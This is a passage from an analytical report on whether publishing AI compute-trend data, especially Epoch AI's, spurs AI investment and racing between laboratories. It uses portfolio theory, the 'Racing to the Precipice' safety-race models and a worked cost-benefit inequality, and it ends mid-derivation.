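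Sevilla stayed at Epoch, but he did not distance himself from the founders' general outlook. He wrote that he supported faster AI development on balance so that people, including his friends and family, could benefit sooner. He put the chance that AI turns out bad for humanity at 15%. He worried about power becoming concentrated and people gradually losing influence, but not much about a violent AI takeover. He also opposed export controls. He said he had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more.

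Critics took this as proof that reducing catastrophic risk was not among the main reasons for Epoch's work. A more sympathetic reading is that Sevilla took a 15% chance of disaster seriously and still thought a long delay would do too much harm. Both readings fit what he wrote. He also said that his views were his own and that Epoch employed people who disagreed with him. The dispute showed that donors and readers should not assume an organisation shares their aims just because it studies a subject they worry about.

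### Whether a producer's motives matter

A producer's motives have little effect on the accuracy of data that other people can recalculate. Anyone who doubts Epoch's figure for Llama 2-70B can recalculate it from the parameter and token counts. Motives could matter more for the least documented models, where the estimate depends on a researcher's judgement about second-hand reports. Even there, the direction of any bias is hard to predict. Someone who wanted to encourage investment might prefer high estimates, to make growth look unstoppable, or low ones, to make catching up look cheap.

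How people have used Epoch's data also counts against the worry that Epoch's views control the data's effects. Sevilla opposes export controls, yet CNAS and IAPS used Epoch's chip data to argue for strict ones. He has also pointed out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of rapid and dangerous AI progress, rely heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagrees with both.

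A producer's motives matter more when it decides what to study and whether to publish it. A group that saw a faster race as a serious harm might publish the growth rate of training compute but share its estimates of each company's capacity only with officials. Epoch, which is neutral about the pace of AI, has no such reason to withhold company figures, and it has published them since September 2026. There is no public record of whether any of its staff objected.

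## How much published trend data adds to AI investment

Epoch counts investors among the people it wants to inform, but what they do with its data is an open question. Premise 3 of the case for publishing is that investor spillover, the AI investment that would not have happened without the data, is small. Suppose Epoch's chart of training compute persuades a fund manager to buy Nvidia shares. Her money goes to the seller. Her purchase adds to AI investment only if purchases like it push up share prices, higher prices make it cheaper for AI companies to raise money, and the companies then spend more.

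Timing also affects the count. If a published forecast leads a company to build a data centre in 2026 instead of 2028, its total spending by the end of 2028 is the same, but developers get the computing power two years earlier. Critics of AI investment mainly worry about speed, so spending that a forecast brings forward counts as spillover in the year it happens. The same amount should then be subtracted from the later year's spillover, because the company has one fewer data centre to build that year.

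### How a published number could attract money

Published data could make investors expect higher returns, make them less uncertain about returns, or convince them that other investors are about to act. A standard rule from portfolio theory covers both the expected return and the uncertainty:

share of portfolio in AI = expected excess return ÷ (risk aversion × variance of the return)

The excess return is what the investor expects AI shares to earn above a safe asset such as government bonds. Risk aversion measures how much she dislikes uncertainty. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely returns vary. With an expected excess return of 5% a year, a standard deviation of 40% and a risk aversion of 2, she would put 0.05 ÷ (2 × 0.16), or about 16%, of her money into AI. That share would rise to about 19% if Epoch's data either raised her expected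 excess return to 6% or left it at 5% but cut the standard deviation to 36%. Accurate data can therefore increase investment in AI even when it doesn't raise expected returns.

Compute data probably removes little of an investor's uncertainty, which is mostly about profits. It is also unclear whether fast growth in training compute should raise her expectations, since it means more sales for Nvidia but higher costs for a laboratory. Meeker, Simons and colleagues (2025), in *Trends*, a slide deck from the venture capital firm BOND, estimate that the leading American developer of language models took in $3.7 billion in 2024 and spent about $5 billion on compute. An investor who learned only that such bills were growing fivefold a year might have decided not to invest.

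Investors also watch one another, because an AI laboratory that raises money today will need more next year, and today's investors lose money if nobody provides it. A start-up might need two investors, each of whom earns 20% if both invest but loses 50% if she invests alone. Investing is worthwhile only if the chance that the other invests is above 50 ÷ 70, or about 71%. If each investor puts that chance at 65%, neither invests. A widely read chart could raise both estimates to 75%, because each investor knows that the other has seen it. Both would then invest without having changed their minds about the technology.

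Unlike the other two effects, this shared expectation depends on publication. A private report can raise one investor's expected return or reduce her uncertainty, but she does not learn from it what other investors have read. Reporting the data confidentially to governments would therefore remove the effect completely, and selling it privately to investment firms would remove most of it.

### The case that the effect is small

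In June 2022, The Economist published a chart headed "The blessings of scale", which showed estimates of training compute since 1950 from a paper by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues. The chart led a reader to question Epoch that year. The reader claimed that work of this kind could do harm, not that the article had.

Sevilla replied that talk of scaling was "unlikely to goad major companies to invest much more in AI", because the incentives were already huge. He also thought people worried about AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss such matters openly and would benefit from the best available estimates.

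The article supports him on the incentives. According to The Economist, American venture capitalists had put a record $115 billion into AI companies in 2021, Nvidia was worth $468 billion, and its executives were already talking about models that would cost $1 billion to train. A reader eager to invest after finishing the article could have found stronger reasons in its text than in the chart. The magazine also chose the heading, and the article included critics who thought the field's obsession with size was a mistake.

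Sevilla's claim is strongest for the companies that spend the most. Microsoft and Google know how much computing power their customers are ordering, and laboratories know how their own models improve with scale. A public estimate that could be off by a factor of three adds almost nothing to this information. Big technology companies also fund much of their AI spending from their own cash flow, as Meeker and colleagues point out, so they don't need to convince outside investors before they build.

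Professional investors can get similar figures elsewhere. SemiAnalysis, whose forecast of Huawei's chip output CNAS used, sells this kind of research, and companies that sell computing power promote it for free. CoreWeave, which rents out chips to AI developers, told a Senate committee that the relationship between compute and performance is "exponential", citing Nvidia's blog. The published scaling laws are less favorable to CoreWeave's business, since error falls more and more slowly as compute grows and each further improvement takes much more compute than the last. An investor who relied on CoreWeave would have expected more from extra compute than one who read the research.

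Sevilla's claim is also limited because it is a judgement rather than a measurement and concerns whether major companies would invest "much more". He did not discuss outside investors, who have become more important as laboratories raise larger sums.

### Outside investors know as little as regulators

The strongest objection to premise 3 comes from the defenders' arguments for premises 1 and 2. Sevilla wrote in 2025 that a few people working closely with AI hold most of the information about it, while policymakers, journalists and other industries get only a "limited and delayed view", according to Epoch AI. Most investors are in the same position as those policymakers. A pension fund cannot inspect OpenAI's training logs, and neither could the European Commission's staff before the AI Act. If Epoch's data is valuable to regulators because they learn something new from it, it should be valuable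 to outside investors for the same reason.

Defenders of publishing compute trend data can't argue that it informs regulators but not investors without pointing to some difference between the two groups. The most obvious difference is speed, which weakens their case. An investor can act on a chart the same afternoon, while the EU took almost 32 months to go from political agreement to enforcing its rules on general-purpose models.

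Investors may have more substitutes for public data than regulators do. They can subscribe to paid research, and a laboratory that is raising money will show its figures to a large investor under a confidentiality agreement. This applies to the biggest funds, but less to small funds, lenders and private shareholders. Governments have substitutes too, since Britain's government also bought advice from Epoch and a government can pass a law that compels disclosure.

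Epoch AI's work has moved much closer to financial analysis since 2022, which weakens the argument that investors and regulators want to know different things. A regulator who applies a compute threshold needs to know the size of training runs, whereas an investor wants to know future profits. That argument was good in 2022, when Epoch mostly published estimates for individual models. Its *Publications* page for November 2026 includes estimates of the kind that stock analysts sell. One is that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Another is that the computing power of the AI chips shipped by Broadcom, a listed company, doubled between the second and third quarters.

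Information about companies mostly helps investors choose between them. A fund that learns of Broadcom's shipments may buy Broadcom and sell Nvidia, which leaves its total stake in AI unchanged. On this view, investors can find Epoch's data valuable enough to pay for, as some do, without it adding to AI investment. The argument works for figures on single companies, but less well for the growth rate of training compute, which bears on whether to invest in AI at all.

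Published data can also reduce investment. An estimate that training runs had stopped growing would discourage people from buying chip shares, and critics who count only the encouraging charts overstate how much the data adds to investment. However, nearly all the well-known trends have pointed upwards since 2022, so discouraging estimates have been mostly hypothetical.

Defenders of this research can add that investor enthusiasm has diminishing returns. Many investors were already eager to fund AI, and chips, electricity and engineers were already scarce, so one more convinced investor would change little. Far fewer officials had thought about training compute, so the same data could change more minds in government. This is the most plausible of the replies because it explains why the same data could affect two equally uninformed groups differently. However, it only addresses which effect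 is larger and doesn't estimate the size of either.

The scarcity argument is also incomplete, because investor enthusiasm could speed up the development of the most capable models even if factories could not produce more chips. Epoch AI points out that the top laboratories do not use most of the world's AI compute, and that growing revenue and funding have let Anthropic and OpenAI expand their compute faster than the world total. A laboratory that raises more money can therefore outbid other users for existing chips. Epoch expects this to become harder within a few years, once the laboratories use a much larger share of the total.

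### What investors have done with trend charts

Investors have used Epoch's work. Meeker and colleagues devote five consecutive slides near the start of their deck to Epoch's charts, which show yearly growth of 260% in training data, 360% in training compute (a factor of 4.6), 200% in the gains from better algorithms, 150% in the performance of leading supercomputers and 167% in the number of large models released. The titles of the first four slides end with "Led To", so the charts form a chain from training data to the number of large models. The slide after the fifth shows the growth of ChatGPT's users and revenue. By ordering the slides this way, Meeker and colleagues suggest that compute growth helped cause a commercial success. A chart of rising costs can raise expected returns when it is presented this way.

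The deck is also a small example of how a chart could become common knowledge among investors. About a week after BOND published it, a member of CFA UK, a professional body for people who work in investment, recommended it on the members' forum in a post called *AI Trends* (2025). The post listed the main topics by slide number, so colleagues could find the section with Epoch's charts. There is no sign that anyone on the forum bought anything because of it.

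BOND would almost certainly have made the deck without Epoch. The five slides that use Epoch's work are about 1.5% of it, and most of the others use different sources, including company accounts and Morgan Stanley. Replacing Epoch's charts with independent ones might have been difficult, because Stanford's AI Index, the obvious alternative, also uses Epoch's work extensively, according to a Stanford researcher whom Epoch AI quotes in its review of 2025. Removing one chart from one deck would change very little, but if Epoch had never published, several other sources would also have contained less.

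The clearest call to act on a published trend concerns capabilities rather than compute. In its essay *2026*, written for company founders, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital wrote that "if there's one exponential curve to bet on", it is the performance of AI systems that work alone for long periods. The curve comes from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Assuming that this length doubles about every seven months, Sequoia projected that AI would reliably complete a day's work by 2028, a year's work by 2034 and a century's work by 2037.

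That essay is good evidence that investors find public trend lines persuasive, or at least expect founders to, but weaker evidence that the curve caused any investment. Sequoia's main claim was that human-level AI had already arrived, based on what coding assistants could do. The exact growth rate does not seem to have mattered much either. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would have moved the essay's date for a century of work from 2037 to about 2030. Sequoia had also paid Epoch for a consultation in 2025, as had the hedge fund Bridgewater, but the essay does not cite Epoch's data.

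On the four grades of reliance, investors have cited trend data and commissioned it. Most of the evidence on governments reaches roughly the same level, although the Bureau of Industry and Security went one grade further when it used Epoch's data for a minor finding in its 2024 reporting proposal. If a citation in an official report counts as governance value, then BOND's slides count as spillover, though a stricter standard would exclude both.

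Epoch's review of 2025 also includes ten comments from people who use its work. They are policy researchers, AI safety researchers, a grant-maker and a Google DeepMind scientist, and none is an investor. This might mean that investors rely on Epoch less, but Epoch chose the comments, and funds have good reason not to reveal where their ideas come from.

### Why rising capex does not show an effect

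AI investment has grown sharply while Epoch AI has been publishing. Meeker and colleagues put the capital expenditure (capex) of six large American technology companies at $212 billion in 2024. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone spent about $410 billion in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). In its article on how much compute the laboratories use, Epoch puts all AI capex at close to $1 trillion a year.

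Companies had many reasons besides publicity about scaling to spend more over the same period, including rising sales of AI services and fear of losing customers to one another, so these figures don't prove that the publicity attracted money. To attribute any of the increase to published data, one would need to know what the four companies would have spent without it.

AI spending also affects how much data is published. According to Epoch AI's review, infrastructure became a major focus of investment and public attention in 2025, and Epoch responded by building databases of chip clusters and large data centres. Its website had 987,000 active users that year, more than four times the previous year's total. More investment made people want more data, so the two would have grown together even if the data had no effect on investors.

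The planned increase in capex for 2026 is $315 billion. If trend data caused a thousandth of that increase, the spillover would be $315 million, or 63 times the $5 million that Epoch spent in 2025. No statistical method could detect an effect that size among all the other causes. The spillover may well be small as a percentage of AI investment, as Premise 3 says, and still be large compared with the cost of the research.

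Investors' beliefs about compute can move stock prices by large amounts in a few days. The best evidence is the release of DeepSeek's model in January 2025, which wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market, as Martens (2025) recounts in *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe*. Investors concluded, too early in Martens's view, that cheap models had broken the scaling law and removed the reason for heavy spending on infrastructure.

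The news in that case came from a developer, not a publisher of trends, so the case is not evidence of how Epoch's charts affect investment. The largest technology companies still spent far more in 2025 than in 2024 despite the crash in prices, which fits Sevilla's view that they base their decisions on their own information. Laboratories and data-centre builders that depend on outside money are more exposed to investors' moods, so any sizeable spillover is more likely to affect their spending than that of Microsoft or Alphabet.

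### What study would identify the effect

Economists could measure the effect on prices with an event study, which compares how shares move just after an announcement with how they move on ordinary days. Epoch published 38 of its short "Data Insights" in 2025, so there are plenty of announcements. The difficulty is noise. Suppose an AI company's shares typically move 3% a day for unrelated reasons. Averaging over 38 release days still leaves a random error of

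3% ÷ √38 ≈ 0.5%

Researchers could then reliably detect only an average effect of at least about 1% per release. They would probably miss an effect of about 0.5%, although 38 such effects in a year would add up to nearly 20%.

Epoch also often publishes when AI is already in the news, which makes it hard to separate the effect of its data on share prices from the effect of other news. It could easily fix this by choosing the release week for each chart at random. Corrections to old estimates offer another test. When Epoch revises the figure for a model that came out months earlier, only the public number has changed, so any movement in prices must come from the publication. However, most corrections are probably too minor to move a share price.

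An experiment with professional investors could help explain any effect. Researchers would show Epoch's compute chart to a randomly chosen half of a group of fund managers, then ask all of them what return they expect from AI companies, how uncertain they are and how much they would invest. A higher average forecast among those who saw the chart would suggest that it affects investment by raising expected returns, and a narrower range would suggest that it does so by reducing uncertainty. The researchers would also have to track the managers' holdings for several months, since people often invest differently from how they say they would in a survey.

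Testing for a shared belief would require another group, whose members see the chart and learn that everyone else in the group has seen it too. If they invest more than managers who saw the chart privately, then knowing that others have seen it affects investment. But many fund managers have already seen Epoch's charts or similar ones, which would make the groups more alike and the measured effect too small. The experiment would be most informative with investors who have not yet put money into AI, such as managers of small pension funds, who are also the least likely to use paid research instead.

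## The objection that the same numbers help rivals race

The racing objection does not depend on investor spillover, because a laboratory that learns it is behind can cut its safety tests without spending more. The objection holds only if rivals learn something new from the estimates about who is ahead, by how much, or what catching up would cost, and if this knowledge leads them, on balance, to take more risks. The second condition is less obvious, because a laboratory that learns it is comfortably ahead could spend longer on testing.

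### Where the objection comes from

People raise the objection mostly in conversation and online comments, and no published work seems to apply it to compute estimates in any detail. The closest is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which considers what happens when AI developers share more of what they know. Bostrom thinks openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good, but he warns that sharing code, scientific findings "and possibly capability" could make competition fiercer just as advanced AI arrives. The winner might then be a developer that had refused any safety method that caused delay.

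Bostrom's warning covers what developers reveal about themselves, whereas Epoch makes estimates from outside. He also adds capability to his list only with a "possibly". Epoch's online critics have mostly complained about other things, such as its funding, its director's views and the colleagues who left to found Mechanize.

Rival companies do see the research, however. Epoch AI lists AI developers among the audience for its public work. On *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI*, Epoch's fundraising page on Manifund, a funder mentioned in Epoch's favour that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had its graphs in a slide deck. The slide deck reaches only the weakest grade of reliance, cited. There is no public record of a laboratory changing its schedule or its safety tests because of a published estimate, so the objection rests largely on theory.

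### Two laboratories in a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Their model has five assumptions:

- Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
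- Safety costs speed, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety. The highest score always wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e, called enmity, runs from 0 to 1. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

The maximum µ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is large, the gap in skill between two teams is usually wider than what the weaker team could gain by dropping its precautions.

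Each team then picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others will do (a Nash equilibrium). Armstrong and colleagues worked out that level under three conditions:

no information (no team knows any capability, even its own): s = µ ÷ (e × n)

private information (each team knows only its own): s = x ÷ (e × n − e + 1)

public information (every team knows all of them): the leader's s = Δ ÷ e

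Here n is the number of teams, x is a team's own capability, and Δ is the leader's lead over the second team. Any result above 1 counts as 1.

Suppose laboratory A has a capability of 1.5 and laboratory B has 1.2, with µ at 2 and enmity at 1. With no information, both choose total safety, and A wins by 0.5 to 0.2 with no chance of disaster. With private information, each sets its safety level at half its capability, so A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.6. A still wins, but with a 25% chance of disaster.

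With public information, A knows that its lead is 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster rises to 70%. A does not choose more because B, which regards losing as no better than a disaster, would give up nearly all its precautions for a chance of winning. B would score 1.2 with no safety, the same as A scores with a safety level of 0.3. If A chose any more safety, B could overtake it and still have some safety left.

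The result reverses if B is much weaker, with a capability of, say, 0.4. Under private information, A doesn't know this, so it still chooses a safety level of 0.75 and runs a 25% risk. Under public information, A knows that its lead is 1.1 and can choose total safety. So even in the model that critics of publication would cite, publishing capabilities makes a lopsided race safer, though it makes a close one more dangerous.

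The overall effect depends on how often races are close. The table applies the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* to four cases, averaging over every possible combination of capabilities.

| Case | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
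| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The first two rows support the objection. Doubling µ makes the race safer under both private and public information, but much more so under private information. With private information, only a weak team takes large risks, and it wins only if its rival is also weak, which becomes rare as µ grows. With public information, a strong team also takes large risks whenever its rival is close, and close rivals become rare more slowly.

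The third row shows the exception Armstrong and colleagues noted, which is that public information can be safer when enmity is low and skill matters little. The fourth row matters more in practice because it has five teams, the number of laboratories Epoch AI counts at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025. With five teams, the race is already so dangerous that public information adds only about half a percentage point to the risk.

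Ignorance is at least as safe as the alternatives in every row, but that column has little bearing on whether to publish, because a laboratory that tests its own models knows roughly how good they are, and closing Epoch's database would not change that. Publication moves laboratories some distance from private towards public information, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns.

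### When luck can decide the winner

The first model assumes that the higher score always wins, which is a strong claim about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a probability. Their model has two states racing for a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system, and keeps the same trade-off between safety and speed:

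chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

The number m is the race's decisiveness, or how reliably a better score leads to victory. With a lead of 0.3, a state wins 65% of the time if m is 2, 86% if m is 6, and almost always if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the higher score always wins and the model becomes the earlier one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness (m) is high. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, the threshold is an m of about 6. Below it, a state that knows it is weak but can't see its rivals' capabilities assumes it is probably behind and cuts its precautions, and because luck matters, it has a fair chance of winning with an unsafe design. If capabilities are public, a state that is far behind can see that cutting corners would gain it little.

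Low decisiveness also makes close races safer. Solving their equations for laboratories A and B, with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and enmity at 1 as before, gives a 61% chance of disaster when m is 6 and 6% when m is 2, compared with 70% in the earlier model. When m is 2, neither laboratory gains much by dropping safety, because the extra speed hardly changes its chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making long-range missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Reliable public figures might have prevented that race. Public information had the opposite effect when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the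 first satellite. The launch proved to the United States that a close rival was ahead, and President Eisenhower revived a delayed satellite project. Each of the paper's four cases illustrates a different combination of narrow or wide gap and private or public information, so they show how the model works but do not test it.

Whether the racing objection applies to AI therefore depends on how decisive the AI race is. Nobody has measured this, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states will see a race as more decisive when they expect fast, predictable progress. Early in the Second World War, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published their results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States greatly increased funding for the bomb.

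Compute trend research could have a similar effect. Rivals that read about scaling laws and fivefold growth learn that spending improves models fairly reliably, which makes the race look more decisive. In both the private and public versions of the model, a very decisive race is more dangerous than one that depends on luck. This argument supports the racing objection better than any comparison between companies does, and it would still apply if researchers published only industry totals, which hide each laboratory's position. But the scaling laws were public before Epoch existed, so its charts can have added only a little to the belief that spending reliably improves models.

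Both models treat capability as fixed, so a team cannot respond to bad news by acquiring more. Emery-Xu and colleagues list fixed budgets among the assumptions that later work should relax. A real laboratory that learned it was behind would probably try to buy more chips before it cut its safety tests. If it raised new money because of the published data, that response would add to investor spillover instead.

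### How much rivals can learn from the estimates

In these models, public information means that each team knows its rivals' capabilities exactly. A team would learn much less from published compute estimates, since compute is only a proxy for capability and the estimates are uncertain.

Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents of computing power in late 2025. The range is wide because outsiders cannot tell how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million, so readers cannot tell which of the two was ahead. The same data clearly show that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI in 2025 and that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was probably fifth. The estimates therefore show wide gaps much better than narrow ones, whereas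 in the race models teams cut safety when they know the gap is narrow. On this evidence, the estimates reveal more of the information that makes a race safer than of the information that makes it dangerous.

This argument assumes that readers pay attention to the uncertainty. If a laboratory took the top of DeepMind's range as fact, it could believe it was behind when it was ahead, much as the US Air Force did in 1957. Neither model includes estimates like this, which are informative but may be wrong, and Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertain capability information only as a possible refinement.

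Training compute for a single model indicates even less about a laboratory's position, because developers spend most of their research compute on experiments rather than final runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates the final runs' share at about 12% (range 6% to 24%) for MiniMax, a Chinese developer, excluding the company's video models. The share at OpenAI was similar. Two companies with equally large training runs could therefore have very different research programmes.

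Much of the information was also public already. Epoch AI calculated the OpenAI figure from the electric power capacity that OpenAI had disclosed. It took Anthropic's 2025 spending from reports in The Information, and the spending of MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, from documents that both companies published when they sold shares in January 2026. A competitor's analysts can read the same reports and filings. Epoch saves them the work of converting the figures to a common unit, which helps a small rival but is of little use to Google.

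### Laboratories, open models and China

Some of Epoch's publications compare rivals directly, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* collects data on the leading laboratories' models, compute and staff in one place. The closest match to the objection is the estimate of 18 November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending at close to $40 billion a year, on the basis of its third quarter. Epoch AI separately reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Anyone can combine these numbers to estimate when Anthropic would catch up:

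ln(50 ÷ 40) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 3) ≈ 0.8 years

That is nine or ten months, if both growth rates hold. The calculation is rough, since it compares one company's full-year budget with another's latest quarter multiplied by four. It also shows the race becoming close, which is when public information is most dangerous in both models. But OpenAI and Anthropic each know their own spending and have good reason to follow press reports about the other's, so they probably learned little from the chart. Meta or a foreign government may have learned more.

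Other comparisons measure capability, which is closer to what the race models assume teams know. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. Epoch measured the gap on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the gap at six to seven months in cyber capabilities, where the leading open model is Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

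A closed developer could decide to test its next model for no more than four months, since open models might match its latest release if it took longer. But it could measure the gap itself by downloading and testing the open models. The same figure is useful to governments. Once a closed model can carry out a new kind of cyberattack, officials have perhaps half a year before anyone can download one that does the same. The AI Diffusion Framework used a similar comparison in its control on model weights, which exempted closed models less capable than the best open one.

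Epoch AI's comparisons of the United States and China could help an American official argue either that the country has time to be careful or that it has none. In November 2026 Epoch estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. But the Chinese model GLM-5.3 trails the American leaders in cyber capabilities by only months. Epoch's *Our latest work* also lists a newsletter from April 2026, "Keeping up with the GPTs", on whether Chinese and open-model companies can compete through talent or distillation (training a model on a stronger one's output). Critics object to telling competitors what it takes to catch up, and this newsletter comes close to doing that.

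Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a lagging state holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up, provided it is weak or the two states are only moderately hostile. Both sides of the export control debate argued from national advantage, which suggests that enmity between the United States and China is not low. There is no evidence so far that either government sped up because of a published compute estimate.

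### Restraint needs the same measurements

Defenders of publication can reply that rivals who want to slow down together also need to know each other's position. The race models partly support this reply. Suppose A and B mind each other's success less, with enmity at 0.5, and both capabilities are public. A then chooses a safety level of 0.6, so its expected payoff is 0.6 and B's is 0.3. If both kept a promise of total safety, A would win without risk, and the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. But B could secretly cut its safety to just under 0.7, overtake A and expect nearly 0.7 instead of 0.5, so the promise holds only if A can detect the cut in time.

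Armstrong and colleagues recognise this. They suggest that teams could escape a race to the bottom by making agreements, and note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust these need. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study pacts in which the state that is behind gives up a risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leading are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states falls within a certain range. Without an estimate of the gap, neither state could judge whether a pact was worth proposing.

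Calls for such agreements have become more concrete. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It argues that companies may soon automate AI research, that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to control the results, and that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea (Gold 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

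The signatories agreed on little beyond that. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi pointed out that they asked for ways to coordinate later and did not call for a slowdown now. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who also signed, describes the task in *Import AI 467* as solving "a giant collective action problem".

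*Pacing the Frontier* mentions neither compute nor verification, so it supports the defenders' reply only by implication. A company that slows down needs to be able to check that its rivals have too, and compute is one of the few things outsiders can measure. The international register of AI chips that Sastry, Heim and colleagues proposed would give the parties to an agreement something to check. Epoch's estimate for Horinger shows that outsiders can already estimate the size of at least some data centres in a rival country.

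Present estimates could not police a tight limit. Suppose governments agreed that no training run should exceed 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated size of the largest so far, and inspectors had only outside estimates that could be wrong by a factor of three. A developer could use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP before the breach was clear. At fivefold annual growth, that is about eight months of progress:

ln 3 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.68 years

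Compute estimates would also help only with agreements about speed. In the example of A and B, the important secret was how much safety B had given up, which counting chips would not reveal. An agreement on safety testing would need inspectors inside the laboratories, who could report in confidence.

Confidential inspection could also replace published figures for an agreement on speed once it was in force. Published figures matter more before then, while governments and companies are deciding whether to negotiate. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. A published estimate can likewise make facts about the race common knowledge, much as a widely read chart can among investors.

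The statement's concern with automated research also affects which figures an agreement would need. AI systems that do research use compute for experiments and running models as well as for large training runs. A limit on the biggest run would therefore miss much of the activity that worries the signatories, so negotiators would want estimates of each laboratory's total capacity, which Epoch began to publish in September 2026. Critics have the most reason to want these estimates kept private, because a rival could use them to work out how far behind it is.

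## Weighing the governance gain against the harm

Published compute data may lead officials to write better rules, but it may also lead investors to spend more and rivals to take more risks. To compare the gain with the harm, both need the same unit. Leaving racing aside for the moment, Epoch should publish if

p × b > f × I × h

The left side is the expected governance value of a year's publications, and the right side is the harm from the investor spillover.

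| Term | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that publishing the data improves a policy that officials would not have improved with private sources alone | Probability |
| b | Benefit of the better policy for as long as it lasts | Dollars |
| f | Share of the year's AI investment that publication causes | Fraction |
| I | AI investment in a year | Dollars |
| h | Harm from each extra dollar of AI investment | Dollars of harm per dollar |

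The governance gain and the harm are both measured in dollars, so anyone who also cares about lives or safety has to give them a dollar value in b and h.

### A worked example

Only investment, *I*, has a published figure. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720–740 billion. The example uses $725 billion. The other values are illustrative: a 1% chance of improving a policy, a benefit of $10 billion, 0.1% of investment caused by publication, and ten cents of harm per extra dollar invested.

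p × b = 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

f × I × h = 0.001 × $725 billion × 0.10 = $72.5 million

Based on these numbers, Epoch should publish. The spillover is $725 million, about what the four companies spend in nine hours (0.001 × 8,760 hours in a year).

The next table shows how far each term could move, with the others fixed, before the two sides were equal.

| Term | Example | Break-even |
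|---|---|---|
| p | 1% | 0.73% |
| b | $10 billion | $7.25 billion |
| f | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| I | $725 billion | $1 trillion |
| h | $0.10 | $0.14 |

A change of less than 40% in any one term reverses the answer. Using Epoch's estimate of all AI capex for I could be enough, since it is close to $1 trillion a year. But estimates of I differ by a factor of only 1.4, whereas p and f could each be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The term h matters most, because people disagree about whether it is positive. If it is negative, extra investment is a benefit, and the inequality holds however small p is.

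For people who think h is positive, the size of the disaster they fear matters less than one might expect. Let L be the loss from an AI catastrophe, u the amount by which a better policy lowers its probability, and v the amount by which each extra dollar raises it. If catastrophe is the main concern, then b = u × L and h = v × L, so

p × u × L > f × I × v × L

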